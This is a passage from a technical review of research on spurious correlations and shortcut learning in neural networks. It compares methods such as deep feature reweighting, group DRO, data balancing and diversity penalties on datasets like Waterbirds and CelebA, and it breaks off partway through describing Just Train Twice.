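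A probe can detect a feature that the network didn't learn in training. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, because random layers pass on a lot of information. A probe can also miss a feature that is present in a form a linear classifier cannot read.

### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights. They tested the networks on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

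| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird matches background 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It did worse than chance on one of these groups, but it classified birds on a grey background almost as accurately as the network trained only on such images.

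Nobody retrained these networks before the second test, so the bird must have influenced their answers all along. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the invented formula. When the background is removed, the bird determines the answer. "Unused" is therefore too strong a description of the bird in this experiment.

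The network in the last row had no correlation to learn from, yet on ordinary test images it did about as badly as the network trained on the usual Waterbirds data. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy by themselves.

The results were similar when the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious cue. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images without the bird. So networks don't always favour backgrounds, even though backgrounds are usually larger.

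### Stacked images, without pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues also used Shah and colleagues' stacked images, along with two easier versions. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. In training, the top half matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. The networks were ResNet-20s trained from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining.

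When the correlation was perfect, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. To find out what the networks represented, the researchers trained probes on images in which top and bottom were unrelated. Blacking out the top half would have been a poor test, because an empty space looks more like a 1 than a 0.

When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the probes recovered the bottom feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. Even when the correlation was perfect, they recovered the second digit and the clothes well, but not the vehicles.

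A control experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the evidence that networks learn the harder feature when the two features are perfectly correlated. The researchers trained networks on only the top digits, so training did not reward learning anything about the bottom half, and then probed them for the bottom feature. The probes still reached 92.5% accuracy for the second digit, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. Training on the complete images gave about the same results for clothes and vehicles, and a clear gain only for the second digit, to 99%. The success with clothes may therefore show only that features learned for one kind of picture also work on another.

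They report a similar result for coloured digits. When each of five classes had its own colour in 99.5% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%. When the correlation was perfect, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. These figures have no matching control, so some of this improvement could also come from features the network learned for another purpose.

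### Does this contradict the earlier findings?

The paper's abstract calls its results "contrary to recent findings" by Shah and colleagues and by Hermann and Lampinen. According to its more cautious detailed discussion, the results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who tested the stacked images only with a perfect correlation and looked only at the networks' answers. The discussion also acknowledges that Hermann and Lampinen, who did probe their networks, found some predictive features suppressed.

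Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a probe can recover the core feature accurately if the correlation is less than perfect, or if the gap in difficulty between the core and spurious features is smaller than the gap between vehicles and digits. Neither condition holds for vehicles with a perfect correlation, the case Shah and colleagues studied. The probe did no better than the control in that case, so the network seems to have learned little or nothing about vehicles.

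In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small fully connected networks on the digits and vehicles, then used *singular value decomposition* to split each layer's weights into separate directions, ranked by strength. Yunis calls the way this decomposition changes during training the network's *spectral dynamics*. In an ordinary network, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits, and there was little signal for the vehicle half.

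Yunis then trained a series of networks, barring each from using the three strongest directions of every earlier network in all layers but the last. The early networks relied entirely on the digit, but later ones came to depend on the vehicle, until swapping cars for trucks made them wrong more than 70% of the time.

Probes on the middle layers identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% for five from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. The early figure is therefore weak evidence that networks represent the vehicle before they use it. The experiment is better evidence that a network can learn about vehicles once it can no longer use the easier feature.

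### Retraining only the last layer

If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, new weights should be enough to correct the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for doing this *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the feature extractor fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group.

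The balanced set for Waterbirds has only 532 images, 133 from each group, while the representation has 2,048 numbers, so the researchers add a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They also repeat the last step ten times with different random selections and average the weights.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets. In MultiNLI, the spurious cue is a negation word.

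| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example. DFR lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

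Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to investigate why group DRO works. On Waterbirds, a network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary one. After DFR retrained the last layer of each, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 89.9%. Across six datasets, none of the specialised training methods kept an advantage of more than 1% or 2% after DFR. Group DRO apparently improves the weights in the last layer and does little for the features beneath it.

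The last layer is not always the main problem, though. Retraining it on Stylized-ImageNet raised a standard ResNet-50's shape bias only from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gives 81%.

### What ImageNet had already taught the network

Izmailov and colleagues also tested how much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. They took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer to the balanced bird images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the whole network on the Waterbirds training set before refitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird types as classes, the extra training raised it from 94.0% to 94.3%.

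They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features. The same caution applies to the 94% on grey backgrounds, which may mostly show that the network kept bird features it already had.

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The background matches the bird type in 95% of the training images, so an imperfect correlation doesn't guarantee that a network learns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues point to the small training set of 4,795 images. A network might fail to learn birds from that many images even if the backgrounds were uninformative, so this result can't be attributed to simplicity bias alone.

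On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, the same procedure without pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. This is better evidence that ordinary training can produce a good representation of the core feature alongside a spurious one. But the core feature is blond hair, and colour is one of the easiest features for a network to extract, so the result is weaker evidence about features that are hard to learn.

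### A test on skin lesions

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images so that the balanced set and the test would include all four groups.

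| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR detected many more cancers but raised more false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

Le and colleagues then used heatmaps to examine individual neurons. Some responded only to the lesion, and DFR could keep these while switching off others that responded mainly to the patch or other irrelevant areas. But some neurons it kept responded to both the lesion and the patch, including one that focused on the patch when it was present and on the lesion otherwise. A new last layer can change how much such a neuron counts, but not what it responds to. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

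The accuracies also suggest that part of the change may simply come from class balance. If the original network had treated a patch as a strong sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a malignant image should have caused more errors, but accuracy was almost the same with and without the patch. The original training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers, so retraining on the balanced set would make the network more likely to answer "malignant" whatever it had learned about patches. The 98.6% in the last row may mean that the new layer learned to recognise pasted patches.

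### Where a network stores the exceptions

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of a ResNet-50 that memorise minority images from Waterbirds. It ranked the network's *channels*, the groups of weights that each produce one map of the image, by the size of their weights or by their effect on the loss. It then zeroed up to three of the top channels.

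This changed training accuracy on a minority group by up to 12.0 percentage points, but on the majority groups by at most 2.2. Accuracy on new minority images stayed relatively stable. You et al. conclude that a few channels memorise minority examples, while the whole network handles majority examples.

Even before the intervention, however, the network classified only about half of its training exceptions correctly (47.8% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land). Such groups probably contain more borderline images than groups with 97% accuracy, so almost any disturbance would affect them more. The stability on new images counts against this explanation, because the network was even less accurate on those images.

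You and colleagues also trained networks to produce similar features with and without their most important channels, which raised worst-group accuracy by 17% for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. This fits their account, but the procedure also gives more weight to difficult images, which could help for other reasons. A network can also memorise some landbirds on water and still represent the bird, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the core feature is missing.

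In some of Chou and Hoang's small transformers, a useful component existed but didn't determine the answer. Chou and Hoang looked for attention heads that helped both on lists where the shortcut was right and on lists where it was wrong. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, 9 of 30 one-layer networks with two heads developed such a head, but only one of the 30 ever answered every misleading list correctly.

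### What remains of the claim about simplicity bias

Simplicity bias does stop networks from learning complex features in some cases. When a digit predicts the label perfectly and the alternative is a photograph of a vehicle, training seems to leave the vehicle largely unlearned. Shah and colleagues' theorem shows that the weights on the slab feature hardly move, so it concerns what the network learns as well as its answers, but it covers only a short period of training.

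*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, an idealised network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature is common and strong enough. A network could still learn the core feature later.

That claim is too strong for networks with shortcuts in general. In the stacked images, even 1% of exceptions can be enough for a network to learn a harder feature from scratch, and pretraining can supply features that a network would not learn from the new dataset. But exceptions don't guarantee that the network will use the harder feature. Shah and colleagues' networks did not use 49 perfect slab features even when the linear feature was only 95% accurate, and without a probe we can't say whether those networks represented the slabs.

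A preference for easy features can also affect the last layer, a linear classifier that can rely most on the most prominent features in the representation. The network has then learned the harder feature but gives it too little weight, and a few hundred balanced examples may be enough to correct that.

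## What does low accuracy on the worst group show?

Researchers who retrain a network's last layer judge the result mainly by worst-group accuracy. A low figure shows that the network does badly on at least one group of examples, but a shortcut is only one possible reason. The examples may also be rare, hard or badly labelled. And a network may rely on a shortcut that none of the chosen groups would reveal.

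### Training for the worst group

A network's *worst-group risk* is its expected loss on the group where that loss is highest. Sagawa and colleagues derive this measure from the broader goal of doing well on any future mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A network with a low worst-group risk will therefore have a low loss whether 5% or 95% of the waterbirds in the test data are on land.

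To minimise the largest group loss on the training data, group DRO keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight.

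Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and a training example from one of them has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then brings it to 0.289 and each of the others to 0.237. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining influence. The trained network receives only the input, not a group label.

### Why a perfect fit leaves little to correct

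Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the MultiNLI groups are defined by the label and whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.

| Test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
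| Group DRO, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training stopped early, worst group | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, had almost nothing left to reduce. It made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also describe it as making little or no difference on Waterbirds, although it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, a clear improvement. On all three datasets, the networks had fitted the training examples from the small groups but had not learned to classify new ones reliably.

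*Regularisation*, which here means anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly, changes this. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the text, or put a strong penalty on large weights. A regularised network has to get some training examples wrong, and the training objective influences which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On new images the figures were 21.3% and 84.6%. Regularisation without group DRO therefore made accuracy worse for the minority. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but the weight penalty didn't.

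Models still generalised less well on small groups. Under group DRO with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points below training accuracy for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Because it depends only on group size, some of the low worst-group accuracy that seems to come from backgrounds may be due to small samples.

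### Spurious correlation, imbalance and missing attributes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, set out four ways in which the make-up of a training set can differ from that of the test. They divide an input x into core features x_core and other attributes a, such as the background, and rewrite the probability of a label y as

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

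The left-hand factor is the evidence from the core features. The middle factor is the extra evidence from the attributes, and it equals 1 if the attributes add none. P(y) is how common the label is. Problems arise when the middle factor or P(y) differs between training and test.

| Kind of shift | What is peculiar about the training data | Example with birds |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label | Waterbirds are mostly on water |
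| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | Few photographs date from dusk |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | Few of the birds are waterbirds |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing | No photograph shows snow |

The formula fits attribute imbalance less well than the others. If dusk photographs are equally rare for waterbirds and landbirds, the middle factor is still 1, and an ideal predictor would lose no accuracy. A real network does worse on them because it has few to learn from, and the formula doesn't describe that effect.

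Many datasets combine several kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance for Waterbirds. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has an unusual background, belongs to the rarer class and has few examples, so low accuracy on it could have any of these causes. They list only attribute imbalance for MultiNLI, even though negation words are a well-known annotation artifact. In the training set, about 76% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest, but only 7% of hypotheses contain one.

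Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information I between attribute A and label Y, scaled by their entropies H so that 1 means a perfect match:

strength = 2 × I(A; Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

Calculated from the training counts, this score is about 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. A cue that rarely appears gets a low score, no matter how misleading it is when it does appear. The difference between CelebA, which they count as a case of spurious correlation, and MultiNLI, which they don't, is therefore one of degree.

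The distinction still matters in practice. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks with 20 methods on 12 datasets. When group labels were unavailable, existing methods consistently raised worst-group accuracy where spurious correlation or class imbalance dominated, but they helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with missing attributes. Balancing only the last layer's training data added 8.1 percentage points for spurious correlation and 11.9 for class imbalance, but nothing for attribute imbalance. For attribute imbalance, balancing the feature extractor's training data added 1.1 points. This makes sense if retraining the last layer can change how much a feature counts but can't add a feature that the network had too few examples to learn.

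### A bad group without a shortcut

Two invented datasets show how large an accuracy gap can arise when a network uses only the bird. In both, every bird appears against plain grey.

In the dusk dataset, 900 test photographs were taken in daytime and 100 at dusk, with the same mix of waterbirds and landbirds. The labellers randomly mislabelled 2% of the daytime birds and 20% of the dusk birds. A network that recognises every bird correctly will therefore score 98% by day and 80% at dusk, or 96.2% overall. No network can be expected to do better at dusk, because the mistakes have no pattern to learn.

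In the island dataset, every label is correct. The birds come from a mainland and an island, which have no species in common. Each has 40 equally common species, half of them waterbirds, so place does not predict the label. The training set has 400 mainland photographs and 40 island ones. Suppose a learner takes no shortcut, recognises every species it has seen and guesses on the rest. The chance that a given island species is missing from the training set is (39/40)^40, or about 36%. The learner will therefore recognise about 64% of island birds and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 82%. It will almost certainly have seen every mainland species, so it will score close to 100% there.

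The two gaps look alike but need different fixes. More island photographs would close the island gap, but more dusk photographs wouldn't close the dusk gap if their labels were equally bad. Repeating the 40 island photographs wouldn't help, because the copies contain no new species. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) notes that Waterbirds itself contains label errors.

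A model can be less accurate on one group than another even when its data are plentiful and perfectly labelled. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor generally performs unequally on groups whose data differ. Suppose that, given everything in their medical records, each member of one group has a 5% risk of a disease and each member of another has a 30% risk. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "healthy" for everyone, which is right for 95% of the low-risk group and 70% of the high-risk group.

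### A shortcut without a bad group

Worst-group accuracy can also be high when a network relies on a shortcut. If every waterbird photograph in the test set had a watermark and no other photograph did, dividing the images by background would not reveal that a network was relying on the watermark.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model that makes such cases easy to follow. Each feature adds its strength to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts it if it disagrees, and a positive score means a right answer. The table uses invented strengths of 1 for the bird, 2.5 for the background and 1.2 for the watermark. The right-hand column is for a model that has learned to ignore backgrounds because they were chosen at random in its training images.

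| Test photograph | Score using all three | Score without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing misleading | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Misleading background | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Misleading watermark | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Both misleading | −2.7 | −0.2 |

If the test includes only photographs with the usual watermarks, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. But the new model misclassifies every photograph with a misleading watermark, including those the old model got right because the background outweighed the watermark. Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported this effect in 2023 and named it after the game Whac-a-Mole. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, removing one more shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst of all the combinations, although it can lower accuracy on others. Measuring accuracy on the worst combination requires knowing every shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,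 and Confounders* similarly criticizes current tests for mostly confirming that a model avoids known shortcuts.

Defining more groups helps only until the groups contain too few images. Ten yes-or-no attributes and two labels would make 2,048 groups, an average of little more than two training images per group in Waterbirds. But the groups don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with gender replaced by a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant attributes added, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used gender itself and 37.8% for ordinary training. Someone still has to choose the attributes, but a rough guess at the relevant one may be enough.

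### Is the correlation what makes the group hard?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that common tests of robustness disagree about which training methods work. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. To find out why, they estimated how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with equal weight on every group, then compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the right labels in the worst group:

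K = log [ P(labels | reweighted network) / P(labels | ordinary network) ]

A high K means that reweighting helps the worst group a lot. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K behaved as it should, rising as the correlation grew stronger and falling when a grey background replaced the scenes.

| Dataset | Spread of accuracy between groups | K |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 2.39 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 1.32 |
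| NICO++ | 11.1 | −0.47 |
| CivilComments (text) | 19.4 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 10.8 | −0.15 |

The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points, after ordinary training. K depends on the type of network, so the values for text and images are not comparable. Waterbirds and NICO++ have similar gaps between groups, but reweighting helps the worst group only on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues also found a low K for Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects photographed around the world, where vision models do worse on images from outside Western countries. They ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are a sensible way to reduce that gap.

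K can mislead whether it is high or low. Reweighting groups also evens out the classes, so a high K may partly reflect class imbalance. K will also be low whenever reweighting fails, whatever the reason. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues' version of reweighting reached only 64.8% on the worst group, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Bell and colleagues report almost identical results when they calculate K with group DRO instead of reweighting. This is hard to reconcile with group DRO's 11-point gain over ordinary training, though K measures probabilities rather than accuracy. A low K is therefore weak evidence that negation words do no harm on MultiNLI.

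### Balancing classes and groups

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with much simpler methods. These methods balance the classes or the groups, either by discarding examples from the larger ones (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting). The table shows worst-group accuracy.

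| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

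Subsampling the groups in Waterbirds leaves only 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet it gave the highest worst-group accuracy. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups can improve a max-margin classifier's worst-group accuracy when extreme examples are fairly common. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation cue in that dataset affects too few examples to justify discarding so much data.

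With ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues' network reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, while Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 60.0%, although both were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues had tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on separate images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. A low worst-group score may therefore depend as much on how the network was tuned as on the data.

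The success of group balancing also does not show what caused the original problem, because balancing removes the spurious correlation, the class imbalance and the relative rarity of the minority groups all at once.

LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes, and the effect on worst-group accuracy depended on which classes the small groups belonged to. In Waterbirds, they cut the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the number of waterbirds. This left about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Discarding people with other hair colours until the classes were equal raised the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy rose.

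Drawing the smaller class more often keeps all the data, but on CelebA and CivilComments it helped only at first. With long training, worst-group accuracy fell to about the level reached without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the few minority examples they saw repeatedly. Idrissi and colleagues avoided this by stopping early. Their best group-reweighted network on CelebA was trained for only three passes and saw about 44% of the majority examples, so reweighting in effect became a form of subsampling.

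### Less biased data, but no more robust

A *coreset* is a small part of a dataset, chosen so that a network trained on it does almost as well as one trained on the whole dataset. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used coresets from ten datasets to test whether less biased training data produce more robust networks. They measured bias as the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a) for any label y and attribute a. A value of 1 would mean no correlation. For Waterbirds with classes of equal size, the value is about 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

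Many selection methods rank examples by difficulty, for instance by how far a trained network's predictions are from the right answers. The hardest examples often come from minority groups, so keeping them tends to weaken the correlation. A network trained on the hardest 40% of Waterbirds images reached 74.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 30.2% for the easiest 40%. On CivilComments, the hardest comments were also less biased than a random selection, but training on them gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 77.4% for the random selection.

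The strength of the spurious correlation does not determine worst-group accuracy by itself. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small coresets with the same number of examples from each group, varying only which examples they took. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower when they chose the hardest examples in each group instead of random ones, although the bias was identical. In several cases, leaving out the hardest 3% of all examples raised worst-group accuracy even though it made the coreset more biased. Many of the hardest examples are probably mislabelled or untypical, as in the dusk dataset.

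### When the group itself matters

In work on fairness, the groups are usually sets of people, and low accuracy on one of them is a concern whatever its cause. A face classifier that recognises blond hair on only 41% of blond men is wrong about the other 59% whether it uses gender as a cue or was trained on too few blond men. Yang and colleagues point out that when a demographic attribute alone defines the groups, maximising worst-group performance is the same as *minimax fairness*, which aims to make the outcome for the worst-off group as good as possible.

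The cause of a group's low accuracy still affects what minimizing the worst-group loss achieves. In the dusk dataset, the dusk group would always have the largest loss because of its bad labels. Group DRO would keep giving that group more weight, and improving on the daytime birds would not lower the worst-group loss.

Higher worst-group accuracy can also have drawbacks that it doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues found that their networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a network's positive answers that are right. A network that flags more X-rays as abnormal may miss fewer sick patients in the worst group but raise more false alarms. Dharmasiri and colleagues call group robustness a "meaningful yet coarse and limited notion of fairness".

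Pfohl and colleagues go further and argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They suggest comparing people with similar characteristics when groups differ in underlying risk, which can show whether a gap comes from the model or from the make-up of the groups. But no comparison within the data can reveal a bias in how people collected or labelled the data, unless someone knows how that bias arose. If doctors had overlooked a disease more often in one group, a model that reproduced their diagnoses perfectly would score 100% on every group and overlook the same patients.

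## Does a remedy for one of the four also fix the others?

If the four names describe one problem, a remedy for one should also work on the others. A method that weakens simplicity bias should raise accuracy on images of waterbirds on land, and a method that raises worst-group accuracy should make networks rely less on shortcuts. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, researchers who use different terms rarely compare their methods with each other's. But they often test them on the same datasets, so some comparison is possible.

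A remedy's success on two problems is imperfect evidence that they share a cause, because one treatment can work on different causes. Paracetamol lowers a fever whether the patient has flu or an infected tooth. Likewise, giving more weight to the examples a network gets wrong might help whether they are rare, hard or at odds with a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple functions can harm a group just because its examples are more complex, even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut. Weakening that preference could then raise worst-group accuracy without removing any shortcut. A remedy's failure is also imperfect evidence that the causes differ, because the researchers may have tuned it badly.

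### Making networks learn harder features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many classifiers at once and penalised any two that relied on the same features. The classifiers can share a feature extractor. For each training example, the researchers compute each classifier's gradient, which describes how its top score would respond to small changes in its input. If two gradients point the same way, the classifiers are probably using the same features. Training minimises

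Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

Here Rᵢ is the ordinary loss of classifier i, gᵢ is its top score, hₖ is its input for training example k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each enough to determine the label. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier when only one of the pictures was informative.

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
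|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 96 networks with the diversity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The ordinary networks had different random starting points, but all relied on the digit. Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs, to counter gradient starvation. It had raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but made no difference here. The diversity penalty did produce networks that used the other pictures.

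The gains were smaller on real photographs. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR), each of six activities has a typical setting in the training images, such as climbing on rock, and a different one in the test images, such as climbing on ice. With the diversity penalty, the average accuracy of 64 classifiers rose from 62.0% to 64.4%, and that of the best one from 64.9% to 67.1%. Spectral decoupling, which failed completely on the collages, did about as well as the penalty on BAR, with 67.0% for the best classifier. The two tests therefore probably don't measure the same weakness.

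Someone also has to pick a classifier from the collection. Teney and colleagues used the test results to identify the best one, which shows what a perfect choice could achieve. In practice, choosing one would require images from new conditions or some other knowledge of the task.

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, erase easy features from a single network instead. Their method, SiFer, works as follows:

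1. Attach a small auxiliary network to a middle layer of the main network. Train it to predict the label from the features already there, without letting this training change the main network.
2. At regular intervals, freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the main network's early layers to push the auxiliary network towards giving every class the same probability.
3. Go on training the main network, and repeat.

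A small network can use only features that are easy to extract at that depth. Once the early layers stop passing these features on, the later layers have to rely on others.

On coloured digits, SiFer raised accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5% when the colour was uninformative. It helped much less on pictures that combined a digit with a vehicle. The network stopped using the digit, but its accuracy when only the vehicle was informative was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary network. Shah and colleagues' networks did far better when trained on similar vehicle photographs alone. Evidently, erasing an easy feature doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the hard one.

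On CelebA, the remedy looks more like it transfers. With SiFer, accuracy on people who go against the correlation between blond hair and gender rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. But hair colour is itself an easy feature, so SiFer may not have helped by drawing out a harder one. Tiwari and Shenoy accept that a simple feature is sometimes the best one, and they use validation data to decide how much to erase. For CelebA, they chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the groups, a measure that requires gender labels.

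### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

Other methods put the preference for easy features to use. If a network learns backgrounds first, the images it gets wrong early in training should include many with a misleading background. *Just Train Twice* turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop before it fits all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
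3. Train a new network on data in which each of those examples appears many times.

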